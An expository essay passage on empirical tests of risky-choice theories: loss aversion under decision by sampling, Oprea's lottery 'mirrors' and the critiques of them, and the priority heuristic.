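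Users of prospect theory usually restrict its parameters, however. They expect a bent weighting curve and a nearly straight value curve, which rules out much of what the formula allows. Einsiedler (2026), in *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories*, therefore drew parameter values from the range that earlier studies support and applied them to the same experiment without fitting. Cumulative prospect theory kept 66% of the completeness it had when fitted, while expected utility theory kept 85% of its own and the theory based on disappointment kept 3%. With its usual parameters, prospect theory was about as restrictive as the disappointment theory and far more accurate. Its success on these gambles is thus partly a new prediction, though the usual parameters suited losses less well than gains.

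That supports using prospect theory to summarize choices between simple gambles, but it does not show that the theory changed the right part of expected utility theory. Like most theories developed in response to Allais, the cumulative version gives up independence but keeps dominance and the assumption that people rank their options consistently. In *Ever Since Allais*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2025) tested all three assumptions together for each participant, without assuming a particular formula. For the vast majority, departures from independence were small compared with departures from consistent ranking, dominance or both.

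## Loss aversion that was predicted to vanish

Prospect theory's factor of 2.25 on losses describes loss aversion but does not explain it. Many researchers treat this number as a fairly stable personal trait that should be much the same whichever gambles a person sees. A rival theory, decision by sampling, implies that an experimenter can double the number, lower it to 1 or push it below 1 just by changing the other gambles on offer.

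### Rank instead of size

The psychologists Neil Stewart, Nick Chater and Gordon Brown proposed decision by sampling in 2006. In their theory, people have no fixed scale for the value of money. A person judges an amount by recalling a sample of other amounts and working out what fraction of them it exceeds. If the sample is $5, $10, $20, $25 and $50, a gain of $12 exceeds two of the five, so its value is 2/5. A gain of $19 also has a value of 2/5, while $21 has a value of 3/5. People compare gains with other gains, and losses with other losses.

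The theory traces loss aversion to the amounts people come across in everyday life. Bank accounts have more small payments going out than coming in. Suppose $100 is larger than 80% of the payments a person remembers making, but larger than only 30% of those she remembers receiving. Losing $100 will then hurt her much more than winning $100 will please her, although she judges both by the same rule. This explanation accommodates loss aversion, which psychologists had already known about for decades.

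Walasek and Stewart (2014) derived a new prediction in *How to Make Loss Aversion Disappear and Reverse* by applying the same rule to the amounts inside an experiment. They started from a 2007 brain-imaging study in which Sabrina Tom and colleagues offered people a series of coin tosses, with gains of up to $40 and losses of up to $20. A $10 loss ranks halfway up the losses and a $20 gain ranks halfway up the gains, so a person who judges by rank should find the two equally large and behave as if losses counted double. Tom and colleagues found a median loss aversion of 1.93. They had made the gains twice as large because earlier studies suggested that people are about twice as sensitive to losses. If decision by sampling is right, that choice helped to produce the figure they expected.

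The general rule takes one line of algebra. Suppose the gains in a series are spread evenly up to a maximum of *M*₁ and the losses evenly up to *M*₂. A gain of *G* then beats a share *G*/*M*₁ of the gains, and a loss of *L* exceeds a share *L*/*M*₂ of the losses. A person accepts the toss if the first share is larger, that is, if

*G* > (*M*₁ / *M*₂) × *L*

The ratio of the largest gain to the largest loss takes the place of the loss aversion number. In the 2007 study it is 40/20 = 2. If gains and losses have the same range, it is 1, and loss aversion should disappear. If losses run up to $40 and gains only up to $20, it is 0.5, and people should weigh gains twice as heavily as losses. Fixed loss aversion would instead give a value of about 2 in every case.

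### Four experiments

In their first experiment, Walasek and Stewart recruited 358 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and assigned them at random to one of four conditions. Gains ran either from $6 to $20 or from $12 to $40, and so did losses. Each person accepted or rejected 64 imaginary coin tosses, one for every pairing of a gain with a loss. The researchers then fitted this equation to each person's answers:

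log odds of accepting = bias + *b*₁ × gain − *b*₂ × loss

The loss aversion coefficient is *b*₂/*b*₁. The bias term captures any general tendency to accept or reject, whatever the amounts.

They repeated the experiment with 423 new people. In Experiment 2, with 429 people, they made the wider range three times the narrower one instead of twice, running from $18 to $60, and tested only the two unequal conditions. In Experiment 3, 88 people each answered 256 questions in a laboratory at the University of Warwick. At the end the experimenter picked one gamble and, if the person had accepted it, tossed a coin and settled it for a tenth of the stakes.

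| Median loss aversion | Wider gains | Equal ranges | Wider losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Predicted from ranks (wider range twice the narrower)** | **2** | **1** | **0.5** |
| Experiment 1a | 1.79 | 1.00 and 1.02 | 0.88 |
| Experiment 1b (repeat) | 1.59 | 1.01 and 1.02 | 0.81 |
| Experiment 3 (real money) | 1.81 | 1.23 | 0.93 |
| **Predicted from ranks (wider range three times the narrower)** | **3** | **1** | **0.33** |
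| Experiment 2 | 2.28 | not tested | 1.01 |

Loss aversion appeared when gains had the wider range and nearly vanished when the ranges were equal. These results fit the theory and contradict the idea that loss aversion is a fixed trait. The reversal was much weaker than expected from ranks alone. Three estimates of loss aversion fell below 1, but none came near 0.5, and only in Experiment 1b was the 95% confidence interval entirely below 1.

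The reversal did not happen in Experiment 2. Walasek and Stewart suggested that the gambles with losses of up to $60 may have been so bad that people rejected most of them or changed their way of deciding. The gambles were bad, since only one of the 64 possible pairs of amounts in that condition (win $20 or lose $18) pays out on average. But Walasek and Stewart made the suggestion after seeing the result, and they called it speculation.

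They also had an explanation for the 1.23 in Experiment 3. If people partly compare the amounts on the screen with amounts they remember from everyday life, the bank-account pattern will push every condition towards loss aversion.

### Different gambles in each condition

Walasek and Stewart had predicted which way the coefficient would move with the range, while users of prospect theory had not expected it to move with the range. The prediction passed the usual tests of novelty because the result was not already known, had not been used to build the theory, and was not predicted by the leading rival. André and de Langhe (2021), in *No Evidence for Loss Aversion Disappearance and Reversal*, objected that the experiments could not show what Walasek and Stewart concluded, because the coefficient had been estimated on different gambles in each condition. It is as if a school gave two classes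 different exams and took the difference in marks for a difference in ability. When André and de Langhe estimated the coefficient only on the gambles that all conditions shared, the pattern disappeared.

They also simulated people who followed three models other than decision by sampling, and fitted the same kind of equation to the simulated choices. Loss aversion again disappeared and reversed. An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a person values any amount at its square root. She treats gains and losses alike, so she has no loss aversion, and she ignores the other gambles. Her log odds of accepting a gamble are proportional to √gain − √loss.

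Square roots rise more slowly as amounts get larger. Between $12 and $40 the root rises by 0.10 per dollar on average, and between $6 and $20 by 0.14. The fitted equation has no place for this curvature, because it assumes that every extra dollar counts the same. With gains up to $40 and losses up to $20, it will therefore attribute about 1.4 times as much weight to losses. With equal ranges it gives 1, and with the ranges swapped it gives 0.7. If she judged amounts by their logarithm instead, the three figures would be 2, 1 and 0.5, exactly those that decision by sampling predicts. (They hold if her choices are noisy. If she applied her rule without error, she would accept whenever the gain was larger, and the coefficient would stay near 1.)

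The gambles that all the conditions share can distinguish the two explanations. In Experiment 1 the two lists of amounts have only $12, $16 and $20 in common, so nine of the 64 gambles appear in every condition. On those nine, gains and losses cover the same amounts, and the square-root person's coefficient is 1 in every condition. Her coefficient should therefore differ between conditions on the full set but not on the shared gambles.

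Walasek and Stewart's measurements matched their prediction, but they probably would have matched it even if people never ranked anything, so the test was not severe in Mayo's sense. Announcing or registering the prediction earlier could not have fixed this, because the fault lay in the auxiliary assumption that the coefficient measures the same thing whatever gambles it comes from. Bleichrodt and L'Haridon (2023), in *Prospect theory's loss aversion is robust to stake size*, raise a similar worry about several other papers that report loss aversion varying with context or vanishing for small stakes. The measures in those papers may mix loss aversion with the curvature of the value function and with distorted probabilities.

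### Accepting the same gamble more often

In their reply, *Acceptance of Mixed Gambles Is Sensitive to the Range of Gains*, Walasek, Mullett and Stewart (2021) concede that nobody should compare coefficients estimated on different gambles, and that on the shared gambles the coefficient does not differ. But the rates at which people accepted those shared gambles differed greatly between conditions, in the direction that ranks predict. The square-root person could not produce this result, because she accepts a coin toss to win or lose $16 half the time, whatever other gambles she has seen. According to the reply, neither could the three models that André and de Langhe simulated.

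The paper shows these rates only in a graph, but an independent study gives figures for its own participants. Rakow, Cheung and Restelli (2020), in *Losing my loss aversion*, gave 154 people 64 coin tosses each, with the range of gains either twice or half as wide as the range of losses. Three tosses with equal stakes (24, 32 and 40) appeared in every condition. People accepted them 30% of the time when gains had the wider range and 66% of the time when losses did. On a later day, 109 of these people returned for a different set of tosses, and the rates were 29% and 53%. Whether the stakes were in pennies or in pounds, people were more willing to bet when losses had the wider range. A fixed degree of loss aversion cannot explain why people accept the same toss more often when the other tosses are worse.

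Walasek and colleagues also argue that the coefficient is too unreliable for us to conclude much from its being the same on the shared gambles. A person who rejects many tosses may be averse to losses or simply reluctant to bet, and a higher estimate of one can be offset by a lower estimate of the other. They took a large existing set of risky choices, split each person's choices randomly into two halves and estimated loss aversion from each. They found no relation between how people ranked on the first half and how they ranked on the second. Estimates from only nine yes-or-no answers per person, as in Experiment 1, would be even less reliable.

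This defence weakens the original result as much as it weakens the criticism. If the coefficient is that unreliable, the values of 1.79, 1 and 0.88 cannot show that loss aversion disappears and reverses. Walasek and colleagues accept this, and now say only that the tendency to reject such gambles can disappear or reverse. They are unsure how much of that tendency is loss aversion and how much is a bias against betting.

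André and de Langhe had proposed a way to separate loss aversion from a reluctance to bet without fitting any equation, which Walasek and colleagues describe in a footnote to the accepted manuscript of *Acceptance of mixed gambles is sensitive to the range of gains*. A reluctance to bet lowers acceptance by a similar amount at every stake, whereas loss aversion lowers it more as the stakes rise, because the extra weight falls on a larger loss. If the range of amounts changes loss aversion, rejections of the shared gambles should rise with the stakes at different rates across conditions. André and de Langhe found that they rose at the same rate.

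Decision by sampling also implies different speeds. With gains up to $40 and losses up to $20, a gain of $12 exceeds none of the eight possible gains, while a loss of $12 exceeds three of the eight possible losses, so the loss ranks higher by 3/8. For a gamble of $20 either way, the counts are two and seven. The loss then ranks higher by 5/8, and people should reject the gamble more often. With the ranges swapped, the gain ranks higher by the same amounts, and acceptance should rise with the stakes. With equal ranges, the stakes should make no difference. The finding of equal speeds conflicts with these predictions, though the evidence is thin, with only three shared stakes in Experiment 1 and six in Experiment 3. Walasek and colleagues reply only that the task cannot separate loss aversion from bias, a point they had already made.

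### Three principles and a repaired experiment

The critics, André and De Langhe (2021), ended the exchange in the journal with *How (Not) To Test Theory with Data*. Their principles are that researchers should look for data that only the theory predicts, not ignore data that contradict it, and fix flawed experiments. They conclude that the reply offers no new insight into where loss aversion comes from or how stable it is.

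That seems too harsh a judgment of the acceptance rates, which do count against a fixed loss aversion. But the first principle applies to them too, because decision by sampling is not the only theory that predicts them. Rakow and colleagues, who were broadly sympathetic to the theory, suggested two other explanations. When losses have the wider range, 86% of the gambles lose money on average, so an even bet may look good compared with the other gambles, even if people don't rank its gain and loss separately. Or people may feel that they ought to accept some of the gambles and settle for the least bad.

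Walasek and Stewart had begun work on the third principle three years before the exchange. In *Context-Dependent Sensitivity to Losses* (2018), they pointed out that their first design could not isolate rank, because an amount in the middle of an evenly spread list is in the middle of both the range and the ranking. So they kept the range fixed and changed how the amounts were bunched within it. In one condition most gains were large and most losses small, so £16 ranked third of seven among the gains but fifth of seven among the losses. The other condition reversed this.

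They also stopped using the coefficient as a measure. Instead, they calculated the share of all possible gain-loss pairs that each person would be more likely to accept than reject. A person who weighs gains and losses equally and has no bias accepts half of them, so a share below 0.5 means loss aversion or reluctance to bet.

If people rank amounts only against others in the experiment, the share should be 0.54 higher when most gains are small and most losses large. The three experiments, with 275, 405 and 188 people, gave differences of 0.08, 0.12 and 0.07. These differences are reliably above zero but about a seventh of the predicted size. In the second experiment, Walasek and Stewart also repeated their earlier manipulation of the range, for which the theory predicts a difference of 0.5, and found 0.08, with a confidence interval that just included zero. Loss aversion weakened but never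 reversed, since the typical person accepted fewer than half of the pairs in every condition.

They then applied the new measure to their four original experiments. The range made a difference of 0.18 to 0.26, about half what the theory predicts, and the share rose clearly above one half only in experiment 1b.

Two further checks did not support the theory. It implies that people who remember the amounts better should respond more strongly to them, but in the first experiment, scores on a memory test were almost unrelated to how many gambles people accepted. In the third experiment, the screen showed every possible gain and loss beside each gamble. This should have made the ranks obvious, but the effect was no larger.

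To explain the small effects, Walasek and Stewart assume, as they did for the 1.23, that people also compare the amounts in the experiment with amounts from outside it. They add that people may sometimes compare gains with losses, which would also shrink the effect. The first assumption is not ad hoc in Popper's sense, since it was part of the theory from the start and has other consequences. Olivola and Sagara, for example, reported in 2009 that the death tolls of past disasters in a country predict how much risk its people will take with lives. But nobody has measured the outside amounts, and Walasek and Stewart concede that without them the theory predicts only which condition will show more loss aversion. An effect of any size in the right direction would therefore fit, although before the experiments the theory had seemed to predict values of 2, 1 and 0.5.

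The study by Rakow and colleagues allows a rough check on whether memories from outside the session affect loss aversion. If the first day's gambles remain in the sample, people who saw the wider gains that day should be more loss-averse on the second. The researchers found no such effect among the 88 people they could compare. People who had decided about pennies on the first day were more loss-averse on the second than those who had decided about pounds, but the researchers had not planned that analysis and call the finding provisional.

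The bunching of amounts also doesn't rule out the idea that people compare whole gambles. When most gains are small and most losses are large, most gambles are bad, so an even bet looks good by comparison. Pairing the amounts differently would distinguish the two explanations. Suppose one group sees four tosses: win $40 or lose $10, win $10 or lose $20, win $20 or lose $30, and win $30 or lose $40. Three of the four are bad bets. A second group sees the same tosses with gains and losses exchanged, so three of the four are good. Both groups see the same four gains and the same four losses, so the gain and the loss in a toss for $25 either way have the same ranks in each group. Decision by sampling therefore implies that both groups will accept this toss equally often, but if people compare whole gambles, the first group should accept it more often.

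### The same prediction from nerve cells

The next test of the pattern came from a different theory. Brochard, Daunizeau and Kahnt (2024), in *Efficient value synthesis in the orbitofrontal cortex explains how loss aversion adapts*, start from the fact that a nerve cell can fire only so fast, so a cell near its limit cannot register the difference between a large gain and a larger one. In their model, the brain adjusts the connections to such cells to keep the amounts it currently encounters within their working range. As the range of gains widens, each extra dollar of gain therefore has less effect. The model involves no ranking, and it implies loss aversion when gains have the wider range, none when the ranges are equal, and a reversal when losses have the wider range.

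They tested it on the data in *fMRI data of mixed gambles* (Botvinik-Nezer, Iwanir and colleagues, 2019), which were collected at Tel Aviv University to find out how much brain-imaging results depend on who does the analysis. Two groups of 54 people lay in a scanner and accepted or rejected 256 coin tosses, one of which could count for real money. Losses ran from 5 to 20 shekels in both groups. Gains ran from 5 to 20 shekels in one group and from 10 to 40 in the other.

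The group with the wider gains was loss-averse and the other was not. Among gambles whose average payoff fell in the band that both groups had seen, the group with wider gains accepted 41% and the other 54%. But the gambles in that band differed between the groups, and Brochard and colleagues estimated the coefficient on each group's full set, so André and de Langhe's objection applies again. One result points the other way. In the first 16 tosses the two groups were equally loss-averse, with an index of about 0.25, where zero means equal weights. By the last 16 the index was 0.41 in the group with wider gains and 0.07 in the other. A person with fixed tastes, like the one who judges by square roots, should show the difference from the start. However, the test for whether the gap grew over time was not significant, so this evidence is weak at most.

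Brochard and colleagues also checked how well a model fitted to one group predicted the other group's choices. With the adjusting connections, the model correctly predicted that people with the wider gains would accept fewer of the gambles in the shared band, but it predicted a difference of 6 points when the observed difference was 13. With fixed connections, it predicted that their acceptance rate would be 10 points higher.

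Choices alone could not settle which mechanism was at work, because a simpler version of the model, in which cells adjust separately to gains and to losses before anything combines them, implies much the same choices. The two versions predict different brain activity. When the range is wide, cells that combine gains and losses should distinguish gains more sharply under the simpler version and less sharply under the other. The scans supported the other version in one of the five parts of the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes, that the researchers examined. But the difference between the groups there had a *p*-value of 0.032 before any correction for testing five parts.

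## Prospect-theory patterns without risk

Decision by sampling explains loss aversion by how people judge amounts of money, and the explanation would apply equally to certain amounts. If people misjudge gambles because gambles are hard to value, rather than because of how they feel about risk, they should make the same errors about certain sums that are just as hard to work out. Ryan Oprea tested this in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity* (2024), where "complexity" means the effort or difficulty of working out what something is worth.

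### One box or all of them

Participants saw a set of 100 boxes, for example 10 that each held $25 and 90 that held nothing. In the lottery version, they would receive the contents of one random box, which gave them a 10% chance of $25. In the version that Oprea calls a deterministic mirror, they would receive the total in all 100 boxes divided by 100, which is $2.50 for certain. The screens were nearly identical, and only the payment rule differed.

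Oprea measured how much a person valued a set by giving her a list of choices between the set and a sure amount that rose by $1 from line to line. The line where she switched to the sure amount showed her value. She may reasonably value the lottery above or below $2.50 because she likes or dislikes risk, but if she values the mirror at anything other than $2.50, she loses money for no reason.

Eight of the 12 sets tested whether people exaggerate small chances of winning or losing and underrate large ones, as prospect theory's weights imply. Two other sets measured loss aversion. In these, half of the boxes held a loss of $10 or $15 and the other half a gain, and participants chose the smallest gain for which they would take the set over nothing. With a loss of $10 and a gain of $14, the mirror pays $2 for certain, so anyone who holds out for a larger gain is turning down $2.

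The study had 673 participants, 184 of them in the main online run. Each person valued all the lotteries and all the mirrors, starting with one set or the other. In the main run, the tendency to overweight some chances and underweight others was 97% as strong in mirrors as in lotteries, and loss aversion was 80% as strong. People who made larger errors of this kind with mirrors also valued lotteries further from their average payoff (a correlation of 0.62). Using four boxes instead of 100, which simplifies the arithmetic, changed little. Among 113 students who played for five times the stakes, the figure for weighting chances fell to 82% and the figure for loss aversion to 54%.

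### What each account predicts

If the errors come only from feelings about risk, people should value mirrors correctly. If they come only from difficulty, mirrors should show them too. If both causes are at work, the errors should appear in mirrors but grow in lotteries. Oprea sorted the participants accordingly, counting an average lean of at least one line on the list as a sign of the pattern:

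| Source of the errors | Lotteries | Mirrors | Participants who fitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feelings about risk | errors | correct values | 14% |
| Difficulty | errors | errors about as large | 59% |
| Both | errors | smaller errors | 22% |

These predictions are less firm than the table makes them look. Difficulty alone implies that people will make errors, but not in which direction. Predicting the direction requires an assumption about the shortcut people take. Oprea lists several candidates from earlier work, including decision by sampling, excess attention to whatever stands out, and a habit of correcting noisy impressions towards what people expected. Researchers developed these explanations for choices between gambles, so the errors about mirrors are a new prediction for them.

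The difficulty account could also explain larger errors in lotteries than in mirrors. Oprea cites experiments by Martínez-Marquina, Niederle and Vespa in which people overbid for an item about 20 percentage points less often when its value was certain, which suggests that risk itself makes a problem harder. Larger errors in lotteries would then fit the second row of the table as well as the third. Oprea also allows that describing the mirrors more clearly might reduce or eliminate the errors people make about them. So although errors in mirrors support the account, their absence would not have refuted it.

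### Does prospect theory apply to a certain sum?

Oprea writes that standard interpretations of prospect theory based on risk preferences predict the pattern only where there is risk. Peter Wakker, an economist who wrote a textbook on prospect theory, denies that anyone held this view. In *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality* (2025), he accepts the basic finding and argues that it supports probability weighting and loss aversion. In 1979 Kahneman and Tversky compared judgments of money with judgments of brightness, loudness and temperature, and noted that their idea about the value of gains and losses came from studies without risk. They also wrote that the departures from expected utility must have "normatively unacceptable consequences". According to Wakker, Oprea has shown more clearly than before what Kahneman and Tversky already believed, that these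 departures are irrational and not specific to risk.

Part of the disagreement is over the word "preferences". In a footnote, Oprea reserves it for the ranking that matters to a person's welfare, while economists normally use it for whatever ranking a person's choices reveal. Wakker agrees that the patterns are not true risk preferences in Oprea's sense, but says this is not new. He thinks the claim is false in the usual sense, because risky choices that share a cause with riskless ones are still risky choices.

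Wakker's argument does not settle what prospect theory predicts for a mirror, because the formula needs an assumption about how people see the boxes. Take the mirror with 90 boxes of $25 and 10 empty ones. If people first work out that it pays $22.50, the formula gives that sure amount a weight of 1, and they will value the mirror correctly. If they instead treat the share of full boxes like a probability, the 1992 estimates give the 90% a weight of 0.71, and they will value the mirror at about $17. If they mistake it for a lottery, they will also value it at about $17, but for the reason prospect theory gives for lotteries.

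Oprea's statement of the prediction relies on the first assumption, and Wakker's defence needs something like the second. Prospect theory leaves framing open, so it gives no basis for choosing between them. The passage about brightness and loudness doesn't help much either, because it concerns how the value of money grows, and a curved value function cannot by itself make someone prefer a smaller certain sum to a larger one. If Wakker may count errors about mirrors as support for the theory while its other defenders count correct values as support, then mirrors test particular assumptions about what people do with the boxes, not prospect theory itself.

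In *Reply to Data Colada*, Oprea agrees that he has not rejected prospect theory. He says the theory has always had two orthodox readings, as a description of people's tastes for risk or of the shortcuts they use because valuing gambles is hard, and that he offers evidence for the second. Which reading is right matters for policy. A regulator has reason to respect someone's decision to pay a lot to insure against a small loss if she dislikes risk, but may have reason to help her decide if she is misjudging what the insurance is worth.

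### A quiz that most people failed

Before valuing anything, participants answered four multiple-choice questions about a set with 50 boxes of $16 and 50 empty ones, once for lotteries and once for mirrors. One question was about the chance of receiving $16, which is 50% for the lottery and zero for the mirror, because the mirror pays $8 for certain. Participants had to correct each mistake before moving on.

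Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity: Comment*, found that 75% of participants made at least one mistake on the quiz. The other 25% largely valued mirrors correctly and lotteries as prospect theory predicts. Participants also violated dominance five to ten times as often as people in previous studies. The research blog Data Colada, where Simonsohn presented the re-analysis, reports a rate of 21%, compared with about 3% in earlier experiments. Even participants with a perfect quiz had a higher rate (12.4%) than those in any earlier experiment. A separate comment announced in July 2025, *New Comment on Oprea (2024)*, reports that 55% of participants valued 90 boxes of $25 below 10 boxes. The 55% and 21% figures are hard to reconcile unless the two analyses count differently, but the second comment also finds that people who avoid this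 error value mirrors much closer to their true worth.

Confusion could produce errors about mirrors in two ways. Some people may have thought the mirrors were lotteries. Others may have answered more or less at random, and random answers tend to err in the direction that prospect theory predicts. Suppose someone picks a line at random from a list of sure amounts running from $0 to $25. For a 10% chance of $25, the average payoff is $2.50 and nine tenths of the list lies above it, so she will probably overvalue the set. For a 90% chance, she will probably undervalue it. Across the eight sets, about 83% of her answers would err in the predicted direction.

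### Means, medians and training

In his longer response, *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, Oprea (2025) points out that the re-analysis both dropped everyone who had made a mistake on the quiz and replaced means with medians. When he dropped the same people but kept the means, the errors about mirrors remained and were highly significant in every task. About three quarters of the errors still ran in the direction of prospect theory, and people's errors about mirrors were still correlated with their departures in lotteries.

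An invented example shows how both sides can be right about the same data. Ten people value a mirror worth $2.50. Six give $2.50 and four give $12.50. The median is $2.50 because most people made no mistake, while the mean is $6.50 because all the mistakes went the same way. Simonsohn (2025), in *"Complexity" 2*, defends the median because the research question is about people, not dollars. If one person out of many offered $1,000, the average would be of little interest. In the actual data for the mirror worth $2.50, only 3% of the values lay near the mean. That is a good argument if the question is how most people value mirrors, but Oprea's claim is about which way the errors lean, and a median can hide that.

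However, the lean is weak evidence for any particular shortcut, since careless answers would also produce it. They would produce the correlation too, because someone who is careless about lotteries is probably careless about mirrors. In *Comment on Oprea's latest AER paper*, Wu (2025) circulated a revised abstract of the re-analysis that makes this argument. Oprea replies that mirrors were meant to detect shortcuts such as drifting towards the middle of the list, and he suspects that much of the disagreement is semantic.

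Oprea also disputes what the quiz measured. He wrote the questions to train people out of confusion, and mistakes about the mirror's payment rule fell by more than half from the first question to the last. Three questions could reveal whether people took mirrors for lotteries, and only 10% of participants gave the answer that fits a lottery on all three. People who made more mistakes on the quiz also showed stronger prospect-theory patterns in lotteries. Oprea argues that if the mistakes came from taking mirrors for lotteries, they should be related only to errors in valuing mirrors. He concludes that the quiz mostly picked out people who put in little effort.

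Careless answers, whether called noise or a response to complexity, matter for prospect theory only if they also explain the earlier evidence for it. Data Colada notes that Kahneman and Tversky relied on simple choices, such as $2.50 for sure or a 10% chance of $25. If people choose at random, half will take the gamble, so careless answers hide a preference in such a choice but cannot create one. Oprea left the high rate of dominance violations for a later reply and pointed instead to a study by Ferdinand Vieider that also used mirrors and reported similar findings, although its participants seldom violated dominance.

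### Reminding people that there is no risk

Studies that also used simple choices for the mirrors have produced conflicting results. According to Oprea, Vieider found that people made nearly identical choices over mirrors and lotteries. George Wu, one of the four critics, ran an experiment with clearer instructions and found large differences. As Data Colada describes it, his participants took more risks with unlikely gains than with likely ones when they chose between lotteries, but showed no such difference with mirrors. Wu's lottery results did not fully fit prospect theory, since only half of the participants took the 10% gamble.

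The largest set of new experiments, with more than 4,000 people, comes from *When Are Decisions Improvable?* (2026), by the economists Douglas Bernheim, Aldo Lucia, Kirby Nielsen and Charles Sprenger. They studied two patterns in choices between gains: risk aversion when little money is at stake, and the common ratio effect, in which people pick the safer option less often once both options' chances of winning have shrunk by the same factor.

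Participants chose between bags of coloured tickets. In the basic risky task, one bag paid a sure amount and the other gave a chance of $30. The sure amount was $1 above the gamble's average payoff in half of the tasks and $1 below it in the other half, so a person who cared only about the average would choose the sure amount 50% of the time. In the riskless version, every ticket in a bag paid the same, but participants had to work out one bag's payment from a formula, such as 80% of $30.

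Some participants filled in a table showing what each ticket paid just before they made each choice, and others filled in the tables only after making all their choices. A later experiment copied Oprea's format, using the same picture for both kinds of task and a rule to draw either one ticket or all of them. Half of those participants also saw a reminder that the riskless tasks involved no risk.

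| | Took the sure amount: risky | Took the plain amount: riskless | Common ratio effect: risky | Common ratio effect: riskless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table after all choices | 76% | 64% | 17 points | 14 points |
| Table before each choice | 74% | 55% | 15 points | 6 points |
| Oprea's format | 78% | 60% | 14 points | 4 points |
| Oprea's format with reminder | 76% | 53% | 10 points | 2 points |

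The first row looks like Oprea's result. In the other rows, the patterns in the risky tasks hardly change, while those in the riskless tasks shrink, in one case almost to nothing. The tables help to explain why. In 12% of the riskless tasks with a table before each choice, participants described at least one option as risky. They took the plain amount in 71% of these tasks, compared with 53% of the rest.

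With Oprea's format and the reminder, people still chose the smaller sum in 27% of the riskless tasks, but the patterns did not appear because mistakes in one direction nearly balanced those in the other. This result counts against Oprea's claim more directly than the medians do, because he claims that people's errors lean towards prospect theory. However, the reminder may have done more than correct a misunderstanding, because it also implies that one answer is right, which could encourage people to calculate.

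In the new experiment with Oprea's format, 75% of people again made at least one mistake on the quiz. Those who made none took the sure amount in 81% of the risky tasks and the plain amount in 49% of the riskless ones, compared with 75% and 58% for those who made mistakes. If mistakes on the quiz were a sign of low effort, and low effort caused the patterns, risk aversion should have been weaker among people with a perfect quiz, but it was slightly stronger. Oprea found the opposite in his lotteries. The difference in method may explain this, since careless answers exaggerate the patterns on a list of sure amounts and dilute them in a simple choice.

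Nobody in these experiments chose between losses, so the results don't bear on Oprea's evidence on loss aversion. Bernheim and colleagues also describe how people who fully understand a riskless task could still seem risk-averse. Someone who distrusts her own arithmetic may prefer the plain $23 to a sum she calculates to be $24. When only one option needed a calculation, participants who had filled in the table correctly but still chose the smaller sum took the plain amount 68% of the time. Their caution was about their own calculations, so it doesn't show whether they value real gambles badly.

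### Which choices could people improve?

Bernheim and colleagues call a choice improvable if someone with the same information, full knowledge of the person's aims and perfect powers of calculation would choose differently. Oprea's argument depends on a reliable way to detect improvable choices, because Oprea infers from people's mistakes about mirrors that they also choose badly between lotteries. Bernheim and colleagues list six explanations for why choices in the two settings might match, and only three imply that the risky choices are improvable. Their evidence mainly supports one of the other three, that people mistake riskless tasks for risky ones.

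That does not show that people's risky choices express settled tastes. The risky patterns were stronger among people who filled in the tables of ticket payments correctly, so the tables give no sign that misunderstanding causes those patterns. But people filled in the table correctly for a quarter of the wrong riskless choices, so this check misses many errors even where the right answer is clear. With risky choices, people can go wrong in more ways that such a table would not reveal.

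Oprea found that people who doubted their own decisions showed the patterns more strongly, which fits the idea that the patterns are mistakes. But in the risky tasks of Bernheim and colleagues, people took the safer option 78% of the time when their confidence was at least 50 out of 100, and 43% of the time when it was lower. If low confidence marks a mistake, the people who took risks were the ones making mistakes. The researchers then asked 600 new participants why they were less than fully confident. For half of the risky choices, the top-rated reason was that the option they had picked might turn out badly.

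## Contests to predict unseen choices

The disputes over dominated gambles, coin tosses and mirrors each depended on a few carefully designed choices. Researchers can also compare theories by scoring their predictions on many choices at once. In an out-of-sample test, they fit each model to part of the data and score it on a part they held back. This exposes overfitting, because chance patterns in the first part will not recur in the second.

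### A heuristic that stops at the first large difference

Expected utility theory and prospect theory both assume that people weigh every prize and add up the results. In *The Priority Heuristic* (2006), Brandstätter, Gigerenzer and Hertwig argue that people do neither. Their priority heuristic, which failed on Birnbaum's dominated gambles, has up to three steps for a choice between two gambles with possible gains:

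1. Compare the smallest prizes. If they differ by at least a tenth of the largest prize on offer, take the gamble whose smallest prize is better.
2. Otherwise, compare the chances of getting the smallest prize. If these differ by at least 10 percentage points, take the gamble with the lower chance.
3. Otherwise, take the gamble with the largest prize.

One of Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 problems offers 3,000 for sure or an 80% chance of 4,000. The smallest prizes, 3,000 and nothing, differ by more than a tenth of 4,000 (400, rounded to 500), so the heuristic's first step selects the sure amount, which 80% of people chose. If both chances are cut to a quarter of their size, the options become a 25% chance of 3,000 and a 20% chance of 4,000. Both smallest prizes are then zero, and the chances of winning nothing differ by only five points, so the third step selects the 4,000, as 65% of people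 did. This is the common ratio effect, and the heuristic reproduces it without any curve for value or probability.

Brandstätter and colleagues tested the heuristic on 260 problems from four published studies. It matched the majority's choice in 87% of them, including all 14 problems from 1979. Cumulative prospect theory matched 77% and Birnbaum's TAX model 69%, but these rivals had to use parameters estimated from other data sets. On one set of 100 random gamble pairs, cumulative prospect theory matched 99% of the majority choices when its parameters were estimated from those choices, but an average of only 82% when they were estimated from other data.

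The published choices were already known, and the heuristic's makers set out to explain the famous ones, so part of this success is accommodation. But they had little room to adjust the heuristic. They took the order of the steps from earlier findings and an experiment with 41 students, and they set the threshold at one tenth because people count in tens. The heuristic also led to a new prediction, that people will take longer over choices that need all three steps. Among 121 students, the median time for gambles with two prizes was 9.3 seconds when one step was enough and 10.1 seconds when the choice needed three. However, a theory in which people hesitate over closely matched gambles might also predict this difference.

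Other evidence about the process was less favourable. *Process models deserve process data* tested several properties that people's attention should have if they follow the heuristic. The heuristic accounted for some of the variation in how much attention people gave to the prizes, but not for how often they moved back and forth between pieces of information.

The heuristic also fails badly when one gamble is much better than the other. Most people prefer a 74% chance of 88 to an 86% chance of 19, but the heuristic's second step selects the 19. On a set of 450 problems, the heuristic beat every rival by at least 16 points in the quarter where the gambles' average payoffs were closest, but did little better than chance in the quarter where they were furthest apart. Brandstätter and colleagues concluded that people use it for difficult choices, in which the larger average payoff is at most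 about twice the smaller.

Even with this restriction, the heuristic could be tested. Glöckner and Betsch (2008), in *Do People Make Decisions Under Risk Based on Ignorance?*, compared it with cumulative prospect theory. The heuristic predicted choices well when the two theories agreed and very badly when they disagreed. Glöckner and Betsch suggested that its earlier success came from problems that could not distinguish the two.

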